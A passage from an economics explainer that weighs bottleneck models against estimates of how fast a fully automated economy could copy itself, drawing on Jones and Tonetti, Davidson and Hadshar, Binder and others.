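where Y is output and α is the share of income that cognitive work earns today. The units are set so that C, P and Y all equal 1 at the start. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily companies switch between the two kinds of work. If cognitive work gets 10% cheaper relative to physical work, and companies respond by using 5% more of it per hour of physical work, σ is about 0.5.

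When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the cognitive term shrinks towards zero as C grows. With unlimited cognitive work and unchanged physical work, output rises by a factor of

(1 − α)^(−σ/(1−σ))

and no further. With α at 0.5, the limit is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 16 when σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

| Cognitive share of income | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.9 |
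|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 5.1 | 38 |
| One half | 1.3 | 2 | 16 | 512 |
| Two thirds | 1.6 | 3 | 81 | 19,683 |

Getting close to the higher limits takes an enormous amount of cognitive work. At σ = 0.5 and equal shares, ten times as much cognitive work raises output by 82%, most of the way to the limit. At σ = 0.8, a thousand times as much raises output only about eightfold, which is half the limit. Since AI needs chips and electricity, the economy might never get close to the higher limits.

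Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the formula to the United States in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They use a σ of 0.3 and a one-third share of output for cognitive work that AI could do. They calculate that output would rise by only 18% even if AI did all of that work with infinite productivity. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so unlimited software would add less than 1% to output.

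Erdil and Besiroglu argue against bottleneck arguments in general that a one-off gain in output can still count as explosive growth if it is large enough and happens quickly. A doubling of output would sustain 30% annual growth for 2.6 years, and a sixteenfold rise would sustain it for about ten and a half years. An 18% gain would sustain it for about eight months.

The shortage would also raise pay for physical work. At σ = 0.5 and equal shares, hourly pay would eventually quadruple, because total income would double and nearly all of it would go to physical work. In the earlier payback example, a $90,000 robot system that saved $30,000 a year in wages took three years to pay for itself. At four times the wage, it would take nine months. The system would cost more too, since its makers would pay the same higher wages, but companies would still have a strong reason to buy robots.

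### How easily does one kind of work replace another?

Most estimates of σ measure how easily companies replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues (2022) with an average of 0.3, and two other studies with values of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Their own σ measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. They treat the published estimates as upper limits for it because those estimates also include the effect of handing whole tasks from people to machines, which makes substitution look easier.

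Spending on computers provides another test of how easily computing can replace other inputs. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies should be spending a growing share of income on it. That share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing got cheaper faster than companies found new uses for it, as expected if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1.

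None of this evidence compares cognitive with physical work directly. They could be harder to substitute for each other than workers and machines are, since even a perfectly planned move still requires someone or something to carry the sofa upstairs. Substitution could also become easier over time. For example, a builder with unlimited design work could switch to houses made in large factory-built sections, which need fewer people on site. An elasticity of substitution between 0.3 and 0.5 seems reasonable for the first few years, and it could be higher once companies have had time to redesign their products.

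Small changes in σ greatly affect the results. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.5, citing the same meta-analysis. With that value, automating all cognitive work raised output by 50%, almost three times the increase in the March version.

### What past automation contributed

The bottleneck argument goes back to the 1960s, when the economist William Baumol observed that a string quartet still needs four players, while factories need fewer and fewer workers for each product. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. As an economy gets richer, a growing share of its spending goes to the things that are hardest to produce more efficiently.

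Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2017. In their model, machines take over one task after another. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes them more productive, but the existing machines are divided among more tasks. The tasks left to people can hold back growth for a long time. The three economists also found that growth could become explosive if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas.

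Jones and Tonetti added data to this approach. In their model, a company automates a task once a machine becomes as cheap as the worker. A car maker that replaces a welder with a robot at that point saves nothing at first. It gains in later years because robots keep improving much faster than welders.

They estimate this difference in speed from US data on total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. They calculate how much of that growth the US would have lost if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 (for private business and farming) or 1987 (for the other industries) while existing machines kept improving.

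| Sector | Productivity growth per year | Machines' lead over people, points per year | Growth lost without new automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |
| Computers and electronics | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |

The leads and the losses are lower bounds. In private business, machines' share of income averaged 35%, and 35% of a 3.6-point lead is about 1.3 points a year, which accounts for all of the productivity growth. Without new automation after 1950, improving the machines on already automated tasks would have added little, because the other tasks would have held output back. Physical tasks would similarly hold back an economy with very capable software but few robots.

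However, these results rest on a weak measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks machines did in each decade. For private business, the estimate rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation had proceeded at half that speed, machines' lead over people would shrink from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1. Estimates of the share of growth due to automation have also varied. The January version put the growth lost without new automation at 134%, while Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain.

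### Slow and fast futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti let automation speed up research as well as production. Better machines help produce new ideas, which improve the machines and make it worthwhile to automate more tasks. They simulate this process at two speeds.

In the slow case, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 2% and reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the fast case, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 percentage points. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the equations, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

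Infinite income is impossible, so that result only means that growth keeps accelerating until the model breaks down. Even in the fast case, 30% growth arrives much later than many AI researchers expect. In the slow case, whether people must always do the last 3% of tasks makes almost no visible difference for 75 years.

Robots fall between the two cases, closer to the slow one. In North America, their prices fell by 2.8% a year after inflation between 2005 and 2019. An allowance of another 2% a year for better quality brings the total improvement to about 5% a year. Complete robot systems probably improved less, because integration costs did not fall with the price of the arm.

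The slow case is sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback from automation to ideas with a single number, and growth explodes if it is above 1. With σ at 0.3, the number is 0.95 for private business, and growth would eventually settle at 19% a year. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, it was 1.40, so growth would explode. In a simplified version of the model, however, the explosion is 178 years away because the feedback starts from a low growth rate.

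Charles Jones makes the general argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can speed up greatly only once AI has automated the vast majority of these weak links. Jones also warns that weak links could make AI more dangerous even as they delay its benefits. For example, an AI that is superhuman at hacking could damage the financial system without any robots.

Critics mostly object to the assumed speed of automation. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes such bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, reports 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which suggests that the projections have risen again since March. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30%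 by then, because automation would come earlier than Jones considers.

That objection is strong for cognitive work, where AI has improved much faster than machines did in the past, but weaker for physical work. Factory robot installations grew only 2.9% a year between 2022 and 2025, and few humanoid robots do paid work. Realistically, growth might follow the fast case for office tasks and something closer to the slow case for manual ones, at least until general-purpose robots work well.

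### If machines did all the work

The case for explosive growth starts from a different assumption, that machines can do every kind of work. Extra machines normally add less and less output, like the laptops in the first section. In a common production function, in which labour earns 70% of income, doubling the machines alone raises output by 23%. If machines can also replace workers, the economy can double both machines and labour, which doubles output. Each extra machine then adds as much as the last, so growth stays high instead of fading.

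For AI to speed up growth dramatically, machines must be able to make more machines. In a review of economists' models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate on its own. Automating research would bring the change sooner, but might not produce it alone. This supports the idea of a physical bottleneck, since production includes mining, building and moving things, and the economy could still be short of workers for these tasks even if AI did all the world's research.

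If machines did research as well as all other work, growth could accelerate. Doubling the machines would more than double output because they would also produce better ideas, and the extra output could support more research. New ideas get harder to find, which weakens this effect. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude from published estimates that growth would accelerate even if doubling the machines, with no new ideas, raised output by only about 60%.

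The paper's simplest model leaves out new ideas and gives the saving rates used in earlier sections. For example, 30% annual growth requires a saving rate of 39% if each AI worker needs a $24,000 humanoid. That rate ignores wear. If machines, computers and robots all lost 30% of their value a year, the economy would have to replace that loss as well as add 30% more, which would double the required saving rate to 78%. No country could plausibly save that much. With robots at that price, 30% growth therefore requires cheaper or longer-lasting machines, fewer robots per AI worker, or better technology.

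Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth and take regulation especially seriously. Governments could keep growth down by restricting AI, although this would probably require lasting cooperation between countries that had a lot to gain from abandoning the restrictions. They give less weight to the objection that people will prefer goods made by humans. They are also unpersuaded by arguments from physical limits, because the people making these arguments rarely calculate how much growth the limits would allow, but they still consider physical bottlenecks an open question.

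### Could automated research get round the bottleneck?

Automating a few areas of research could be enough to start explosive growth, according to a newer model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In this model, progress in one sector's research makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

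Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 1.5 doublings of research effort. If AI does the research, one doubling of efficiency provides only one doubling of effort, so progress slows. Now suppose the same improvement also leads to better chips and more money for research, which together add another 0.6 doublings of effort. The total is 1.6, more than the 1.5 required, so progress speeds up.

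In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth then rises without limit within six years. This is much faster than Jones and Tonetti's result, probably mainly because software research needs no people from the start of the simulation. Even the fast case in Jones and Tonetti's model begins with automation at a speed seen in the past.

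Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not change the conclusion as long as task automation advances quickly enough. It may do so for cognitive work, but automating physical work requires robots, and the production estimates in the previous section suggest at most 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, even after a breakthrough in 2027. The feedback could therefore run quickly in software while the production of food, houses and machines responded much more slowly.

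Research can also require physical work. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Unlimited thinking would speed up cancer research much less than software engineering, because a cancer researcher may need to grow cells, treat patients and wait for results, while a software engineer can test an idea on a computer in minutes.

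### More hands, and better directed

The limit on output rises in proportion to physical work, so making people's physical work more productive raises the limit too. In a study for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could increase physical output about tenfold before robots took over the work. If so, unlimited thinking would raise total output twentyfold at σ = 0.5 and equal shares, instead of twofold, and physical work would hardly limit growth for a decade.

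In the estimate, workers become about twice as productive, organisations become about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers doubles. Multiplying these factors gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call the study a rough research note and say they are unsure how large these gains might be.

The physical workforce would grow if people who lost cognitive jobs took up physical ones. If a share c of workers have cognitive jobs and a fraction m of them switch, the physical workforce grows by a factor of 1 + m × c/(1 − c). It can double only if c is at least half, and if c is exactly half, everyone with a cognitive job has to switch. If c is 30%, the physical workforce grows by 43% if all of them switch and by 21% if half do. Worldwide, c is probably well below half, because billions of people already do physical work.

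Some people could not move into physical work because of age, health or where they live, and others would retire. New workers also need tools. In the production function with a 70% labour share, doubling the workers but not the equipment raises output by 62%. Evening and night shifts would help, since two people can share one excavator. A large rise in pay for physical work would draw in more people than any past change in the job market, so an output gain of about 40% seems possible over several years.

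**More productive workers.** Davidson and Hadshar imagine workers wearing cameras and microphones so that AI can watch what they do and advise them. An apprentice electrician, for example, could get expert instructions on every job. They base their estimate of a twofold gain in productivity on research that found the best workers in a company are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, and on US labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour.

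Pay at the top of that range is only a third higher than in the middle, and some of the difference reflects region and type of job rather than skill. The best workers also owe some of their advantage to strength, speed or years of practice, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. On an assembly line, the line sets the pace for everyone. But Davidson and Hadshar point out that AI might find methods that even the best workers don't use today. A gain of 30% would close between 30% and 60% of the gap with the best workers, and a larger average gain across all manual jobs seems optimistic.

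Better-run organisations are the largest factor and the least certain. Top companies are about three times as productive as the average, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could bring the rest up to that level through better planning. Poor planning does waste a lot of physical work, such as when builders wait for deliveries or crews travel to jobs without the right parts.

But top companies also tend to have newer equipment, better locations and products that sell at higher prices, and AI planning would not give other companies these advantages. Top companies probably also employ better workers, in which case multiplying this factor by the previous one counts part of their advantage twice. Some of their lead may come from taking customers from rivals, which companies cannot all do at once. A 50% gain from planning alone would be very large.

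| Factor | Forethought estimate | More cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | 1.3 |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | 1.5 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.4 |
| All three together | 12 (rounded to 10) | 2.7 |

The cautious figures are rough judgements, but they still imply a large effect. The next table shows how many years the economy could grow at 30% before reaching the limit. It assumes that cognitive work is unlimited and that cognitive and physical work each earn half of all income today.

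| σ | Physical work unchanged | Physical work × 2.7 | Physical work × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 years | 5.0 years | 9.9 years |
| 0.5 | 2.6 years | 6.5 years | 11.4 years |
| 0.8 | 10.6 years | 14.4 years | 19.3 years |

These are upper limits, since reaching them would require the economy to make all the changes as fast as 30% growth demands. Companies would have to reorganise, and millions of people would have to learn new trades within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar expect the pace to depend on regulation and how quickly people adapt. If the changes took twenty years, at σ = 0.5 they would add about 9% a year to growth under the cautious estimate and about 16% under the tenfold estimate.

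## How fast could an automated economy copy itself?

If machines could do every job in production, an economy using today's production methods could probably double its output every one to two years, as long as it reinvested most of what it made. The first doubling would take longer, perhaps four or five years, because today's economy makes few of the machines that make other machines. Both estimates start from full automation, so they don't show when robots will be able to do the work.

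### Machines that make machines

The industrial explosion is a hypothesised feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Its speed depends on how long a set of machines takes to make a copy of itself. The self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. It is also called the Von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

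Suppose an island has 100 identical machines that make nothing but more machines. Together they make 60 a year, while 10 wear out, so the self-reproduction rate is 0.5 a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it is finished, the number of machines doubles in ln 2 / 0.5, or 1.4 years. If the islanders instead use a third of the machines to make food and clothes, the rest build 40 machines a year, the growth rate falls to 0.3, and doubling takes 2.3 years.

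These rates compound continuously, so each is lower than the growth it produces over a full year. A rate of 0.5 gives 65% growth after a year (e^0.5 − 1). Explosive growth, defined as 30% a year, corresponds to a rate of 0.26.

Making machines takes materials, and making those materials takes more machines. Suppose that making $100 of machines a year takes $100 of equipment in machine shops and $50 of steel, and that making the steel takes another $100 of equipment in mills. The economy then has $200 of equipment and adds $100 a year, so it grows 50% a year before wear. If steel were free, it would grow 100% a year, because half of the new machines would no longer have to go to the mills.

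### Estimates from factories and robots

Davidson and Hadshar made a similar comparison for US manufacturing, which adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year with about $5.4 trillion of capital (their article prints both figures as billions). If factories could turn all that value into more factories, they would replace their own capital in about 2.1 years.

That estimate of the copying time could be too low or too high. It leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories, and these would also have to grow. But most factories stand idle for part of the week because few people want to work nights and weekends. If robots kept them running around the clock, the same equipment would make more, and the copying time might fall to 12–18 months.

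Davidson and Hadshar also consider how soon a robot would earn back its cost, which gives a much shorter time. A robot that works all 8,760 hours of the year, at the pace of a person paid $30 an hour, does about $260,000 of work. If it costs $30,000, it pays for itself in about six weeks. The economy would take far longer than that to double, because the robot needs tools, materials and a building before it can make anything, and its work would lose much of its value once robots were plentiful.

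Davidson and Hadshar estimate that an automated economy could copy itself about once a year, assuming current physical technology and AI that does all the thinking. They expect growth to speed up after that, with the growth rate doubling each time the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after each doubling. The next doublings would take six months, three months and so on, and the whole series would take two years. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, the series would take ten years. Neither series could continue to the end, because materials take time to process and move, but the difference shows how much depends on the rate of improvement.

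### Binder's input-output model

Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast an automated economy could copy itself. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry, such as the dollars of electricity that go into each dollar of aluminium.

Binder took the US tables for 2017, which cover 398 industries, and added official data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. He also added roads, water systems and public power stations, which raised the total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. The self-reproduction rate *g* is then the solution to

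x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed for every industry to grow at the rate *g*. Only one rate and one mix of industries satisfy the equation with every industry's output above zero. It is the steel example again, with 398 goods instead of two.

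Binder assumes no new technology beyond what it takes to replace workers. Each robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it works around the clock. The data centres that supply the robots' intelligence cost about $425,000 for every 130 workers replaced. At these costs, the economy could grow by about 75% a year (a continuous rate of 0.56) if factories used their equipment as they do today. If all plants ran day and night, as in wartime, it could grow by about 120% a year (a continuous rate of 0.79).

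| Use of equipment | Free labour | $30,000 robots | Robots and computing ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Full capacity, existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Emergency, day and night | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

This economy would make almost no consumer goods. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output today to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and metal production from 0.6% to 6.7%.

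The next table shows how the rate falls as Binder makes the model more realistic. In the mining row, mines and oil and gas wells need twice as much equipment. In the delay row, new equipment comes into use after a month and new buildings after six months. In the last row, people consume part of the output.

| What the model includes | As today | Emergency | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
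| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus more expensive mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Plus consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With all of these factors included and equipment used as it is today, the economy would grow by 26% a year, just short of explosive growth. If equipment were used as intensively as in an emergency, the economy would grow by 38% a year. Consumption slows growth by far the most, followed by delays, while robots and computing reduce it by only about 8%.

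The result also holds outside the US. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser tables and found an average of 0.54, excluding Britain and Ireland because of data problems. Germany had the lowest rate, 0.39. Binder could not find reliable data for China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, but expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more workers and less equipment.

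These rates describe physical output, but explosive growth is defined by the value of output. Binder does not convert one into the other, because goods that machines make in huge numbers would become much cheaper. If the world doubled its steel and machinery every year, economic statistics could therefore show slower growth than that.

### Does the price of robots matter?

Binder's most surprising result is that the price of robots hardly affects growth. At $30,000 each, they and the computers that run them lower the rate only from 0.61 to 0.56. A later essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), goes further and says that even a tenfold increase in their cost would not change growth significantly. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people can do.)

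Binder's own table does not support the stronger claim. When robots and computing cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls by about 40%. At today's use of equipment, the economy would then double in 2.1 years instead of 1.2, growing by 39% a year if it reinvested everything. Adding the same allowances for mining, delays and consumption would bring growth at emergency use of equipment down to roughly 20% a year.

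The time the economy needs to copy itself is one divided by its growth rate. With free labour, this is 1.64 years. Robots and computing add 0.15 years at the assumed cost and 1.39 years at ten times that cost, so the added time rises almost in proportion to the cost. If this pattern holds, growth with full reinvestment would stay above 30% a year until robots and computing cost about 16 times as much as Binder assumes, or about 26 times at emergency use.

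The cost per worker replaced could plausibly be several times higher than Binder's. His $30,000 robot costs only $7,500 for each worker it replaces. A typical industrial robot system today costs about $92,000 with integration. If it replaces one worker on each of two shifts, that is $46,000 per worker, six times as much. Unitree's average humanoid is cheaper than Binder's robot, at $24,000, but its output is far lower. If it ran around the clock at 40% of a person's pace, it would cost $15,000 per worker.

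Durability matters even more. In the pessimistic case of the earlier cost calculation, a $50,000 humanoid would do the equivalent of only 2,000 hours of human work before it wore out. Paying people for that work at $30 an hour would cost $60,000, so an economy staffed by such robots would spend 83 cents replacing them for every dollar of wages it saved. In the optimistic case, a $25,000 robot would last 20,000 hours, and replacing it would cost only about 4 cents per dollar of wages saved.

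Robots should also get cheaper as the economy automates, because part of their price is the wages of the people who make them and their parts. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit on economic growth?*, a forum post, makes this point about complex equipment such as hospital MRI scanners. Manufacturers make few of them, so the price of each one includes a large share of the cost of the skilled work behind them. If that work cost almost nothing, the price would fall even without mass production.

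Binder's result therefore holds for robots that work as well as people and last for years. Whether such robots cost $20,000 or $60,000 makes little difference to how fast an automated economy could grow. Price matters more before full automation, when companies are still deciding whether to replace people.

### How long the first doubling would take

The self-reproduction rate applies to an economy that already consists mostly of machine shops, steel mills and building sites. A simple formula gives an idea of how long it would take to get there. Suppose investors put a share *s* of today's yearly output Y into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. Its capital K then changes by

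dK/dt = gK + sY

Starting from nothing, the automated sector's capital after *t* years is

K(t) = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

If each dollar of yearly output needs *k* dollars of capital, the sector produces as much as the whole existing economy once K reaches kY. Total output has then doubled, and solving for the time gives

t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

The US economy has about $3 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and it invests about 13% of its output in buildings, equipment and other physical capital. With *g* at 0.6, the first doubling would take ln(1 + 0.6 × 3 / 0.13) / 0.6, or about 4.5 years. Later doublings would take 1.2 years each.

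| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 6.8 years |

The sector soon grows mostly from its own output, so the amount invested matters less than one might expect. Investing even 0.045% of output, the share the world now spends on robot systems, would be enough for a doubling in about 14 years at a rate of 0.6. This assumes the money buys complete automated supply chains, from mines to machine tools, which no company can buy today.

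The formula also assumes that investors can turn any kind of output into machines, but a haircut or a block of flats can't become a lathe. Binder therefore modelled the change across 71 sectors, with a planner who directs investment to maximise growth. In the model, consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels.

In this model, machinery and metal production double within months because the United States now makes so little of both compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest important sectors to grow, because they are already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital. Since everything needs energy, Binder uses utility output as the best single measure of the size of the economy.

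| Case | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as today, no delays | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency use, no delays | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency use, half-year delay, 50% of output saved | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Emergency use, one-year delay, 30% of output saved | 6.7 | more than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling once construction delays are included. Saving more than about 70% of output would not speed this up, since the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Converting existing buildings and equipment would shorten it by no more than a few months, because most are in use and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing.

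In Binder's model, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The early part of that path is broadly consistent with Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2030 if demand surged, which Binder gives as 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Their estimate accounts for scarce parts such as precision gears, while Binder's model groups such parts into much larger sectors. A shortage of one component could therefore delay the start of this growth without showing up in the model.

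Real investors would probably be slower than the planner, because they have to guess whether demand for steel and machine tools will keep growing, while the planner knows it will. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. Factories might even employ more people during the boom. The model also starts with automated production already working, so it leaves out the time needed to test the first factories. Companies might make up some of that time by building more automated capacity beforehand.

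### Chips

Some readers of Binder's series thought computer chips could be the real limit, because every robot needs computing power and advanced chip plants are slow and complicated to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy would need, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Companies can compensate for long construction times by starting more plants at once.

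This reply addresses the cost of chips better than the time needed to make them. A sector's share of spending is a poor guide to how fast it can grow, as the shortage of planetary gears for humanoids shows. Advanced chips depend on extremely precise equipment from a few suppliers, who could not immediately produce more of it even if spending rose. Binder acknowledged that the model could hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector and that he had not studied chips in detail.

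The amount of computing needed is also uncertain. Binder's figure relies on an estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If AI needed 1,000 times the assumed amount, replacing one worker would take nearly eight servers, or about $3.3 million of equipment. Binder accepts that this would slow growth considerably, but expects the effect to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

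### Oil, minerals and energy

An economy that doubled every year would also need far more raw materials, and companies would have to extract them from poorer deposits. Copper is the main worry among common metals. Doubling the world's capital would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, and the ore would fall from about 0.5% copper to 0.37%. Mines would then need more equipment for each tonne, but Binder estimated that metals as a whole would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02, because mining is a small part of the economy. Companies could also use aluminium for much of the wiring.

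Oil is a bigger problem because companies have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and quadrupling the economy would use up most of the rest. If producing oil and gas took ten times as much equipment, the growth rate at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.41 per year. Replacing fossil fuels would also slow growth. An economy running on solar power, with batteries that store four hours of output, would grow at 0.45 per year, and one running on nuclear power at 0.50. Either would double in about a year and a half if it reinvested everything. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high for today's technology.

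The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* warns more broadly that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. Binder's figures support this for oil, where even a tenfold increase is out of reach. The limit for metals is much further away. A thirtyfold increase would also take almost five doublings, by which time AI would probably have changed many production methods. The warning is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth at these rates could last for decades, but a weaker reason to doubt the first few doublings.

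The same article objects that explosive growth depends on constant returns to capital, meaning that doubling the machines exactly doubles output. If returns fell slightly short of that, growth would slow gradually. For example, if each doubling of machines raised output by 87%, the growth rate would halve after ten doublings, when the economy would be hundreds of times larger.

### Consumption

Some readers asked who would buy everything such an economy produced, since people can only use so much. In the model, most of the output is machinery for making more machinery, so owners who want to expand can do so without selling it to consumers. But they would eventually want something in return. How long the expansion could last depends on how long they are willing to wait.

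Binder uses a standard economic formula for this choice, in which growth equals (g − ρ) / η. Here g is the self-reproduction rate, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and η is how strongly they prefer steady consumption to low consumption now and high consumption later. The growth rates in the last row of the second table fit a ρ of 0.1 and an η of 1.5. With an η of 2, a self-reproduction rate of 0.59 would give a continuous growth rate of only about 0.25, or 28% a year.

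However, a few owners who reinvested more than the rest would soon control most of production. Binder gives the example of two equal countries that could each grow at a rate of 0.8 per year. If one reinvested all its output and the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years. Fear of falling behind a rival might therefore keep investment high, especially if the output could be turned into weapons. According to Binder, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and the goods going to people would double just as fast.

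Unmet demand also leaves room for a lot of growth. Binder estimates that raising everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. That would take about a decade, including the slow start.

### Tasks that machines can't do

The calculation holds only if machines do every job in the supply chain. Childcare and singing can stay with people without slowing steel production, but a steel mill that needs human repairers can't expand faster than it can find them. The previous section described why Jones and Tonetti expect bottlenecks like this to hold back growth for decades.

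Binder replies that people who lose other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, and he expects companies to have automated the last tasks by then. Twentyfold growth is more than four doublings, so the remaining tasks would hardly limit growth for several years.

How much production could grow depends heavily on the share of tasks that still need people and on how easily workers could move into them. If one task in five needed people, production could grow only fivefold, and if only half of workers could do those tasks, it could grow only two and a half times. Learning to repair a rolling mill or wire a substation takes years, although AI advice could shorten that. Today's robots fall well short of automating four tasks in five, since most factory tasks outside welding, painting and handling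 still need people.

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post sharing an interview with Binder, argues that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That seems right. Binder writes that forecasts of slow growth are implicitly forecasts that full automation will not happen, and accepts that they may be correct. The input-output tables can't show whether full automation will happen, because they record how industries produce things today, not what robots will learn to do.

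### Regulation

Governments could also block growth this fast. Binder expects regulation to slow the building of automated factories but, like Erdil and Besiroglu, thinks a worldwide ban would be very hard to maintain, because companies would build wherever the rules allowed it.

This argument is more convincing for a permanent worldwide ban than for delays. Factories, mines and power lines need land and permits, and neighbours often object to them. Even if equipment arrived at once, a two-year average delay for buildings would cut the growth rate at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.49. Builders pay for materials gradually, so the average delay is about half the construction time, and a two-year delay corresponds to projects that take four years. Many power and mining projects already take that long. With full reinvestment, a rate of 0.49 still means growth of 63% a year, but after consumption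 growth might be only about 30%.

### Faster methods of production

Today's factories are designed for an economy in which workers are expensive and must be kept safe and comfortable. Binder also estimated how much faster an automated economy could grow if it used methods suited to robots. It would not need offices, canteens or payroll departments. It could run every factory more like the best ones, and it could build lighter equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year.

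Older production methods would also help. A 1947 steel mill employed far more people than a modern one but needed less machinery per tonne of steel. When robots are cheap, the old mill's methods are the better choice. In the US tables, the self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947 because companies replaced workers with equipment.

With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the self-reproduction rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months before allowing for consumption. Parts of this estimate are quite speculative. The figures for how much lighter equipment could be are an AI model's engineering judgements and are not based on measurements. Binder could compare old and new methods for only 97 of the 398 industries, and some of those comparisons use inflation-adjusted prices instead of tonnes or kilowatt-hours.

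Methods that use more labour and less machinery need more robots for each tonne of output, so expensive or short-lived robots would slow growth more than in the original model. The faster estimates therefore depend even more on robots being cheap, durable and as capable as people.

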